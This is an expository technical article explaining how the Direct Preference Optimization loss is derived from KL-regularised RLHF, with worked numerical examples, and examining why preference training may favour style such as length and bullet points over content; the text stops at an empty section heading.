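# Direct Preference Optimization: how its loss works and why it often learns style

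## What does DPO train on, and what counts as style?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which counts as better. Training raises the model's probability of the better response relative to the worse one, with a frozen copy of the model as the baseline. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI credited for much of the first ChatGPT's success. Lambert (2025) recalls in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF had an early reputation for being "just style transfer". DPO attracts the same suspicion, that a model trained on preferences learns the look of good answers (their length, bullet points and tone) more readily than what made them good. Testing that suspicion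 requires knowing what the training data contains and what "style" covers.

### From predicting text to comparing answers

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ gives the probability of the whole response. The model is therefore a probability distribution over responses, $\pi(y \mid x)$, which researchers call a policy. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

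$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. If the three tokens of a short response have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the response has probability 0.01 and log-probability −4.6. No term in the sum can be positive, so longer responses tend to have lower totals. A hyphen that opens a bullet point contributes a term just as a word that carries the main fact does.

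After pretraining on large amounts of text, a language model mostly just continues the text it is given. In Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B Base completed "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, followed by a jumble of executive orders, treaty amendments and calendar trivia. Developers usually address this first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts with good responses and train the model to raise the log-probability of each token in those responses. This teaches the model to answer questions, but the data contains only responses to imitate and doesn't show what a worse answer looks like.

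DPO trains on preference data. Each record is a triplet $(x, y_w, y_l)$ of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, where $w$ and $l$ stand for winning and losing (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, the SFT model writes both responses and human labellers pick one. These responses are on-policy, meaning that they come from the model being trained. Many developers instead reuse existing datasets of responses by other models or people, which makes the data off-policy. Both kinds of data are appealing partly because people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer themselves.

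### Rewards and the KL penalty

Turning choices into something a computer can optimise takes an assumption about how people choose. The most common one is the Bradley–Terry model. It posits that every response has a reward $r(x, y)$, a single number that nobody observes, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

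Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. When the two rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, rising to 88% for a difference of 2 and 95% for a difference of 3. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, which will matter for the derivation of DPO's loss. The more important point for style is that the reward is a single number. It combines everything a labeller liked about a response, such as its accuracy or its headings, and doesn't show how much each contributed.

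Classic RLHF estimates the reward with a separate network, the reward model. Developers usually build it from the SFT model by adding a layer that outputs one score, and train it to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$ averaged over the pairs. The loss for a pair is 0.69 when the two responses score equally, 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower.

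Then comes the reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (typically proximal policy optimization, or PPO) shifts the policy towards higher scores. There is an obvious danger in this. The reward model has seen only certain kinds of text, and a policy that wanders far from them can earn high scores for poor answers, or collapse into repeating one answer that scores well. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for distance from a frozen reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model:

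$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses that the policy generates. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The penalty for moving away from the reference policy is this divergence multiplied by the constant $\beta$. Suppose the reference policy splits evenly between two responses with rewards 1 and 0. Putting 90% on the better one raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.9, at a divergence of 0.37. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.04, much less than the gain of 0.4. With $\beta = 2$, the penalty is 0.74, which exceeds the gain, and the best policy puts only about 62% on the better response.

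Rafailov and colleagues showed how to train without the separate reward model and the sampling loop. DPO starts from the same penalised objective but trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. Its logistic loss measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. When the SFT model that generated the responses is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use that as the reference.

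In open post-training pipelines of 2025 and 2026, DPO typically sits between SFT and a final stage of reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how the Allen Institute for AI took both the reasoning version ("Think") and the chat version ("Instruct") of its models through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The Think preference set had 200,000 prompts and the Instruct set about 260,000. The paper notes that most recent efforts to build reasoning models had left out preference tuning, with SmolLM3 as an exception. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a DPO stage that reused Olmo 3's reasoning pairs, but this stage lowered benchmark accuracy until the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread work across the model's expert sub-networks. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a short DPO run after distillation, in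 which a model learns from another model's outputs, and before reinforcement learning. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three usual ingredients. Some pipelines skip DPO. *ZGCM-1* (2026) and *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) both describe SFT followed directly by reinforcement learning. The Arcee model was a preliminary release, and its post-training was light because pretraining had taken most of the developers' time on the cluster.

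### One pair, several explanations

Take the prompt "Why does the Moon have phases?" and suppose that a dataset contains this chosen response:

The Moon has phases because we see its sunlit half from a changing angle. As the Moon circles the Earth about once a month, the share of the lit half that faces us grows and shrinks. The lit half faces away from us at new moon and towards us at full moon. The Earth's shadow reaches the Moon only during a lunar eclipse.

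The rejected response is a single line:

> The Moon has phases because the Earth's shadow covers part of it.

The rejected response makes the common mistake of confusing the moon's phases with eclipses. The chosen response gives the right cause, but it is also longer, at 76 words to 12, and most of it is a bulleted list.

The dataset records only which response won. Suppose the chosen response leads by 2 on the Bradley–Terry scale, so that 88% of labellers would pick it. The whole lead might come from its correct explanation. Or labellers might be unable to tell which explanation is right and pick the response that looks more thorough. Accuracy and appearance might also contribute 1 each. All three possibilities predict the same 88%, so collecting a thousand more votes on this pair would not distinguish them.

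Pairs in which the correct answer is the plainer one would help. For example, the first sentence of the chosen response is a correct, plain answer of fourteen words. If it were paired with a long, bulleted, incorrect answer about the Earth's shadow moving across the Moon, labellers who care about accuracy would pick the short answer and labellers who care about appearance would pick the long one. A dataset with many such pairs contains evidence about why labellers preferred a response. There is very little of that evidence when the correct answers are nearly always long and bulleted.

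Preference pairs can also be made without a labeller. For much of Olmo 3's preference data, Ettinger and colleagues took the chosen response from Qwen3 32B, which has 32 billion parameters, and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, which has 0.6 billion, without comparing the two answers to each prompt. The larger model's answer is probably better, because that model is much more capable, but they observe that it also writes longer responses. "Chosen" in these pairs means "written by the larger model", so the chosen responses reflect all of that model's habits along with its better reasoning.

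### Style, content and spurious features

Style is how a response presents its material: its length, formatting, tone and phrasing. Content is what the response says or does, including whether its facts are right, its reasoning is sound and it meets the request. Lambert uses "style" more narrowly, for something close to tone, and "format" for the structure of an answer. Both count as style here.

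He describes preference fine-tuning as largely about style, with a smaller gain in capabilities, but he objects to calling it "just" style because style "is intertwined with what the information is". His examples support this, possibly more than he intended. To illustrate format, he compares a one-sentence answer about sleeping better with a long one that has headings and lists. Only the long answer recommends morning light and, for persistent problems, seeing a clinician. He also prints answers to the question of what RLHF is from two versions of Tülu 3 70B, an earlier Allen Institute model. One version was trained with only SFT, the other with SFT and DPO. He judges the information similar and the DPO answer longer and more structured, which seems fair, but the DPO answer also has an entry on inverse reinforcement learning, a related technique that is missing from the SFT answer. One prompt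 proves little about DPO in general, but it illustrates why comparing two raw answers seldom isolates style, since a longer, more structured answer usually contains extra claims.

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal. According to *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), a popular test for causation is to change one variable and see whether the other changes. For classifiers, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, define a spurious attribute as one that occurs with more than one class, so a model that uses it as a shortcut for one class will misclassify examples of other classes that have it.

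The causal test fits preference data badly. If labellers like bullet points, adding bullets to an answer causes it to win more often, so the bullets are not spurious by that test, even if whoever commissioned the labels wanted only accuracy. For preference data, it makes more sense to call a feature spurious when it predicts which response won in the training data but is not what the preference was meant to reward. The bullets in the Moon pair are spurious if the aim was correct astronomy, but not if it was answers that people can skim on a phone. This definition depends on somebody's intention, which the pairs do not contain.

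Whether a feature counts as style or content also depends on the prompt. A rough test is to rewrite the response without the feature, keep every claim, and ask whether it still does what the prompt asked for. By this test, the bullets in the Moon answer are style, because the same sentences in a paragraph would be less convenient to read but would still answer the question. If the prompt were instead "Give the eight phases of the Moon as a numbered list, in order", the numbered list would be content, because a paragraph with the same eight names in the right order would not comply.

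About 42,000 of the prompts in Olmo 3's Instruct preference set, roughly one in six, belong to a category that Ettinger and colleagues call precise instruction following. These prompts include constraints that a program can check. Stripping the formatting from every response in the dataset to remove style could also remove part of what some of these prompts ask for.

Length raises the same difficulty. Ettinger and colleagues regard the longer responses that preference tuning produces as useful for reasoning tasks but often undesirable in ordinary chat. A proof may need the extra lines, while the Moon answer could be cut in half and still be right.

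Tone is probably the hardest case. Another of Lambert's examples is a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt reply is to practise a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The warm reply acknowledges the stress before giving advice. In an answer about the Moon, that warmth would plainly be style. But a person who writes that they are panicking has arguably asked for reassurance, in which case the blunt reply leaves part of the request unmet. Two careful annotators could therefore disagree about whether a model that learned to write the warm reply had improved in style or in content.

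## How does the DPO loss follow from a KL-regularised reward model?

Rafailov and colleagues could merge the two stages of RLHF into one because earlier work had solved the KL-regularised reinforcement learning problem exactly. That solution can be rearranged to give the reward as a function of the policy, so training the policy also trains a reward model.

### The best policy for a known reward

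Fix one prompt $x$ and suppose, for the moment, that every possible response has a known reward. RLHF's penalised objective is then a sum over responses:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The trick is to move the reward inside the logarithm. Since $r = \beta \log \exp(r/\beta)$, the sum becomes

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}$$

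This is nearly a KL divergence between $\pi$ and the expression in the denominator. The only obstacle is that the denominator's values don't add up to 1 over all responses. Dividing them by their total, which statisticians call the partition function, turns them into a proper policy:

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

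The objective is then

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for every policy, so the best policy is the one with zero divergence from $\pi^*$, which is $\pi^*$ itself. Its probabilities are the reference probabilities multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled to sum to 1.

Suppose that there are only three possible answers to the question of why the Moon has phases. The rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so that labellers in effect give a point for being correct and another for bullets. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives these results:

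| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Optimal probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and wrong | 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| Plain and correct | 0.3 | 1 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| Bulleted and correct | 0.2 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

Here $Z$ is 0.5 + 0.3*e* + 0.2*e*², or about 2.79. The optimal policy has an average reward of 1.35 and a penalty of 0.32, for a score of 1.03. The reference policy would score 0.70. Always giving the bulleted answer would get the full reward of 2 but a penalty of 1.61, for a score of 0.39.

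The plain, correct answer becomes slightly less probable even though its reward is above the reference policy's average of 0.7. A response gains probability only if its reward exceeds $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is 1.03 here.

### From the policy back to the reward

For a real language model, nobody can compute $Z(x)$. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, and the sum runs over all of them. Rafailov and colleagues avoid the sum by solving the formula for the reward instead:

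$$r(x,y) = \beta\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

In the table, adding $\log Z = 1.03$ to the log-ratios returns the rewards 0, 1 and 2. The partition function is still there, but it has the same value for every response to the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Substituting the expression for each reward makes $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancel:

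$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The log-ratios in the table differ by 1, as the rewards do. The partition function cancels because labellers compare responses to the same prompt. If they scored each response out of ten instead, the partition function would remain. Rafailov and colleagues show that it also cancels under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings of several responses to one prompt.

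What remains is to replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with $\pi_\theta$, the model being trained, and to choose its parameters $\theta$ so that the observed labels are as probable as possible. For each pair, write $m_\theta$ for the difference inside $\sigma$, with the fractions split into separate logarithms:

$$m_\theta = \beta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\big] - \beta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

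The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of the label's probability, averaged over the $N$ pairs in the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma(m_\theta)$$

This is the reward-model loss with the network's score replaced by $\beta$ times the log-ratio, which is the implicit reward. The margin is $m_\theta$. Each pair requires four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference policy, and the code is only a few lines long.

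The Moon example confirms that this loss leads to the right policy. Labellers prefer the bulleted, correct answer to the plain, wrong one 88% of the time, so the average loss on that comparison is lowest at a margin of 2. For the plain, correct answer against the plain, wrong one, the best margin is 1. Only the probabilities 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53 give both margins and add up to 1. Training can therefore find the optimal policy from the labels, without the rewards or $Z$.

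### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Since only differences between rewards affect the labels, rewards of 10, 11 and 12 would fit the Moon example as well as 0, 1 and 2. They would also produce the same optimal policy, because the extra factor $e^{10}$ multiplies every term in the numerator and in $Z$ alike. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt:

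$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$$

The shift can differ between prompts, for example +10 for the Moon question and −3 for a request for a sonnet. It changes nothing, since the model only chooses among answers to the same prompt. DPO's formula selects the reward with $Z(x) = 1$ from each class of equivalent rewards, which in the example gives the values −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97 in the last column. An implicit reward can therefore be used to rank answers about the Moon, but not to judge whether one of them is better than a sonnet.

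Theorem 1 of the DPO paper shows that each of these classes contains a reward of the form $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ for some policy $\pi$, provided that the reference policy gives every response a positive probability and $\beta$ is positive. A further proposition shows that each class contains exactly one such reward. Replacing the reward network with log-ratios therefore doesn't rule out any reward that could have explained the labels.

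In the theorem, however, "some policy" can be any assignment of probabilities to responses, as if the model had a separate adjustable entry for every response to every prompt. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a particular neural network can represent the policy, that training on a finite number of pairs will find it, or that the reward behind the labels is the one the developer intended.

This matters for style because the theorem applies equally to rewards for word count, a friendly tone or accuracy. Suppose labellers in effect award one point per bullet, and $\beta = 1$. The optimal policy then multiplies the odds of a response with three bullets, relative to one with none, by $e^3$, or about 20. In the Moon example, labellers value bullets as much as correctness, and the plain, correct answer falls from 30% to 29% while the bulleted one rises from 20% to 53%. If labellers cared only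 about correctness, the rewards would be 0, 1 and 1, and the same formula would give the plain, correct answer 44% and the bulleted one 29%.

A model that learns to use bullets from labellers who like them is therefore behaving as the derivation predicts. An RLHF reward model trained on the same labels would learn to reward bullets too. An argument that DPO learns a stronger preference for style than the labels contain must rest on the limits of the data, the network or the training process, rather than on this algebra.

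### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the most controlled experiment, GPT-2 Large continued the openings of IMDb film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The reward was higher for more positive text, so the target was something close to tone. Across 22 training runs with several methods, DPO achieved the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence, beating even a version of PPO that had direct access to the classifier.

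The other experiments used human preference data, with GPT-4 as the judge. The DPO model's summaries of Reddit posts were judged better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. When the same models summarised news articles, which were not in the preference data, the figures were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. In single-turn dialogue, DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the chosen responses in Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations.

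When given a simple prompt, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so Rafailov and colleagues used a prompt that asked for concision. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 47% of the time with the simple prompt and 54% with the second, while human raters preferred them 58% of the time.

In one published sample, a user asks for help with an essay on the Civil Rights Movement. GPT-4 judged the DPO model's answer more helpful because it was more detailed than the dataset's chosen response, which only offered to help plan the essay. But one of those details was the false claim that African Americans "were then the dominant racial and ethnic group in the United States". A win rate based on such judgments reflects both content and style, much as a preference label does.

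### When do DPO and RLHF part ways?

DPO is equivalent to RLHF under three main assumptions: preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the data cover the relevant responses, and the policy can represent the optimum.

DPO and RLHF both assume the Bradley–Terry model, so its failures usually hurt both. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) proves that DPO has the same optimal policy as learning a reward and then optimising it, and uses this to show that a failure of RLHF also applies to DPO. IIA, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, is the assumption that the odds between two responses don't depend on which others are available.

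Labellers could violate Bradley–Terry by choosing the more accurate answer when the difference in accuracy is obvious and the longer one otherwise. Suppose they compare a short answer with no errors, a medium one with one error and a long one with two, and notice only a gap of two errors. They will prefer medium to short and long to medium, but short to long. No set of rewards can produce this cycle. If the dataset contains each comparison equally often, and labellers are equally consistent on all three, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives every answer the same reward. Training on these labels would therefore reward neither accuracy nor length, even though both influenced the labels.

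Labellers also differ in their preferences. Liu and colleagues point out that conventional DPO treats them as if they all agreed, which can skew the model towards the majority's preferences.

The two methods differ more clearly on responses that the dataset doesn't cover. If the Moon dataset compares only the two plain answers, DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever the correct one has a log-ratio 1 higher than the wrong one. Probabilities of about 0.30 for the wrong answer, 0.50 for the correct one and 0.20 for the bulleted one satisfy this condition. So do 0.04, 0.06 and 0.90, although no labeller saw the bulleted answer. DPO doesn't penalise the jump to 0.90 because its loss contains only the responses in the dataset. RLHF would penalise it because it measures the KL divergence on responses that the policy generates, though a reward model that overrated the bulleted answer could still raise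 its probability.

*KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) cites a result by Song and colleagues that DPO has no performance guarantee under some conditions. The paper's own guarantee for DPO requires the implicit reward to be bounded, which limits how far any response's probability can move from its reference value.

The assumption about the policy is the hardest to satisfy. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) proves that RLHF and DPO coincide if the reward model and the policy's implicit reward can express the same set of rewards, and if the network can represent the optimal policies. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) also relies on an unconstrained policy for its one-to-one match between policies and rewards. Real networks are constrained because they have far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so a change that makes one response more probable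 also changes the probabilities of many others.

### What breaks when the policy is restricted?

Statisticians call a model misspecified when none of its settings can reproduce the process that generated the data. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO then settles for the closest implicit reward within the set $\mathcal{R}$ that the network can express:

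$$\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{x,\,y,\,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\; d_{\text{KL}}\Big(p^*(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\Big\|\,p_r(y \succ y' \mid x)\Big)$$

Here $p^*$ is the true preference probability, $p_r$ is the one that reward $r$ implies, and $n_{x,y,y'}$ is the number of times the dataset compares the two responses. If some reward in $\mathcal{R}$ fits every comparison, these counts don't affect the solution. Otherwise they determine which errors the model makes.

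Gopalan and colleagues construct a small example in which this fails badly. It has a good response with reward 3, a middling one with reward 2 and a poor one with reward 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$, and the probabilities of these responses are proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1 respectively. At the start, $\theta = 0$ and each has a probability of one third. Raising $\theta$ favours the middling response over the poor one, but also the poor one over the good one.

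Now suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the middling and poor responses. Labellers prefer the middling one 73% of the time, and with $\beta = 1$ the policy matches this when $\theta$ is about 1. The middling response's probability rises to 67% and the good one's falls to 9%. The average reward drops from 2 to 1.85, so training has made the model worse. More labels in the same proportions would not help, since the result already assumes unlimited data from a true Bradley–Terry model. If most comparisons were between the good and middling responses instead, $\theta$ would move in the right direction. RLHF with an accurate reward model and the same one-parameter policy would set $\theta$ to about −1 and give the good response a probability of about 66%.

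The example also shows that coverage isn't enough, because the reference policy gives all three responses the same probability. But a policy with one parameter is an extreme case. The general analysis is also an approximation that holds for large $\beta$, which keeps the policy close to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues used a $\beta$ of only 0.1 by default.

There is some evidence from real language models. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each training response. These numbers absorb the part of the true reward that the network can't express, and a constraint stops them from absorbing the part that RLHF would use to improve the policy. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult questions in many subjects. Accuracy was 25% before training, 27% after DPO and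 39% after AuxDPO. AuxDPO also did clearly better than DPO on smaller models when they trained only the last block of the network, a setting where misspecification should be severe. These results fit their explanation, although the extra numbers could also help in other ways, such as by absorbing noise in the labels.

A restricted network can favour either DPO or RLHF, depending on whether the policy or the reward model is restricted. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the two methods with unlimited data. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy can't represent the optimum, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. Collecting new pairs from the model during training may not close the gap. If only the reward model is inadequate, DPO does at least as well as RLHF, since it doesn't use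 one. If both are inadequate, either method can win. In their experiments with GPT-2 Large, RLHF did better when they froze half of the policy's layers, and DPO did better when they froze most of the reward model.

Shi and colleagues also explain why the policy is more likely than the reward model to be the weak part. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy has to express the same preference token by token, so the probability of the first token must already reflect how good the responses that begin with it tend to be. A simple reward can therefore require a complicated policy, which takes more data to learn. In their construction with two-token responses, the reward depends on $k$ out of $d$ features. With $n$ preference pairs, the error of a suitable reward learner shrinks like $k \log d / n$, while DPO's shrinks like $d/n$. For 10 relevant features out of 1,000, the numerators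 are roughly 69 and 1,000, ignoring constants.

Neither paper tests whether these limits favour style. They would if a network could raise the probability of bulleted answers across many prompts more easily than it could raise that of correct ones. The closest reward the network could express would then be partly a reward for bullets, even if the labellers cared only about correctness.

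## What does the reference-corrected margin measure, and how does it drive training?

DPO's loss depends on a pair of responses only through the margin. Take one pair with β = 0.1 and these log-probabilities:

| Response | Reference policy | Policy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −120 | −118 | +2 |
| Rejected | −90 | −95 | −5 |

The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 5) = 0.7, and the loss is −log σ(0.7), or about 0.40. Before training, the policy was identical to the reference policy, so the margin was 0 and the loss was 0.69. The model has improved on this pair by DPO's measure, and the pair now counts as correct in the reward accuracy.

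The policy is still far more likely to write the rejected response than the chosen one. The rejected response's log-probability is 23 higher, which makes it about ten billion times as probable. Under the reference policy, the gap was 30, or about ten trillion to one. The margin is β times the amount by which training has narrowed this log-probability gap, so it can be positive even while the rejected response remains more probable.

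Suppose instead that the policy's log-probabilities were −125 and −102. The log-ratios would be −5 and −12, and the margin and the loss would be the same. But the chosen response would be about 150 times less probable than before training. Adding the same number to both log-probabilities never changes the margin, so the loss for a pair does not fix the chosen response's probability.

### What the reference removes and what it leaves

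Subtracting the reference log-probabilities corrects for how likely each response was before training, so every pair starts with a margin of zero. A good answer can be improbable because it has unusual names or phrasing, or because it has more tokens. Without the reference, the pair above would start with a margin of −3, and training would push hardest on pairs whose chosen response was improbable from the start.

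In *Differential Information*, Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) interpret the log-ratio as a description of the change from one policy to another. They divide the new policy's probabilities by the reference policy's and rescale the results to sum to 1. If the change made safe sentences more likely, the resulting distribution would favour safe sentences. They prove that the log-ratio is the only form of reward that recovers the target policy when the preferences encode this change. The proof requires the rejected responses to come from a policy that falls short of the reference policy in much the same way as the reference falls short of the target. Real datasets will meet this condition only roughly.

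Subtracting the reference log-probability cancels only the stylistic habits the model had before training, so any new habit counts in full. Like a log-probability, a log-ratio is a sum over tokens. If the probability of a hyphen at the start of a line rises from 0.20 to 0.54, the hyphen adds about 1 to the sum. A word that states the right cause of the Moon's phases adds the same amount if its probability rises by the same factor. The chosen response's gain of 2 in the example could therefore come from the hyphens of two bullet points, even if the words that state the facts are no more probable than before.

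A token can raise the chosen response's log-ratio only until its probability reaches 1. If the reference policy already gives the token a probability of 0.95, it can add at most 0.05, while a token that starts at 0.20 can add up to 1.6. If the reference policy gives the whole chosen response a log-probability of −120, its log-ratio can't exceed 120, because no log-probability can exceed zero. The rejected response's log-ratio has no lower limit, so the policy can always widen the margin by making that response less likely.

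### The gradient

Training computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the effect of a small change in each parameter, and moves the parameters in the opposite direction. For one pair, Rafailov and colleagues derive

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m_\theta)\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The bracket gives the direction, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m_\theta)$ is the pair's weight. It is the probability that the implicit reward currently assigns to the wrong label:

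| Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Every pair starts with a weight of one half, whether its responses differ in their facts or only in their formatting. During training, pairs that the policy quickly learns to separate lose weight, while pairs with a negative margin gain it. The reference policy appears only in the weight, so it affects how strongly a pair pushes on the parameters but not the direction of the push, which depends only on the current policy and the two responses.

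When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the language model could degenerate, probably because each pair then keeps pushing the policy at full strength however well the policy already separates its two responses. But the weight may not fade fast enough. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, reports that rejected responses that are easy to tell apart often still produce large, noisy gradients after this weighting.

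β has two effects. First, it sets the exchange rate between log-probabilities and the margin. To reach a margin of 2, the policy must change the gap between the two log-probabilities by 20 if β is 0.1, but only by 4 if β is 0.5. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference policy. Second, β multiplies the gradient. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, observe that a larger β strengthens the update when the margin is negative and weakens it when the margin is positive. The second half of that is only true once the margin passes about 1.3. In the worked example, doubling β to 0.2 would raise the factor $\beta\,\sigma(-m_\theta)$ from 0.033 to 0.040, while a β of 0.5 would lower it to 0.015.

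### Unanimous labels and IPO

The weight never reaches zero. If a pair has only one label, a larger margin always lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum. If labellers disagreed about the pair, the margin would stop growing, as in the Moon example, where the best-fitting margin for an 88% preference was 2.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, give the general result. If a share α of labellers prefers the chosen response, the ideal policy satisfies

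$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

As α approaches 1, the last factor grows without limit for any value of β. The KL penalty from which DPO is derived then no longer limits how far the ideal policy moves. This matters in practice because, as Chen and colleagues point out, most preference datasets either use a single labeller or publish only the majority's choice. A response that 88% of people would prefer then looks like one that everybody prefers. However, developers stop training long before the margin approaches infinity, and similar pairs with opposite labels still push the network's shared parameters in opposite directions.

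Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) gives the margin a finite target. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, start from a more general objective:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[\Psi\big(p^*(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here the policy writes $y$, some other policy writes $y'$, and Ψ is an increasing function of the probability that labellers prefer $y$. RLHF and DPO correspond to a Ψ that turns the probability into log-odds. Moving from a 99% preference to a 100% one raises the log-odds from 4.6 to infinity. IPO uses the probability itself, so the same move is worth only 0.01. In the notation used here, its loss for a pair is

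$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(m_\theta - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

In the worked example, the margin of 0.7 has already passed the target, so IPO would push it back down while DPO would continue to raise it. With many labels for the same pair, the two losses have these ideal margins:

| Share preferring the chosen response | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| 88% | 2.0 | 0.38 |
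| 99% | 4.6 | 0.49 |
| 100% | No limit | 0.50 |

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, notes that the original paper's evidence for IPO includes a synthetic experiment with a handful of options, in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not. The experiment demonstrates the mechanism but provides little evidence about language models. IPO also cannot distinguish content from style. It limits how much the policy learns from a pair, but the policy can reach a margin of one half by favoring bullets as easily as by favoring facts.

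### Ranking accuracy

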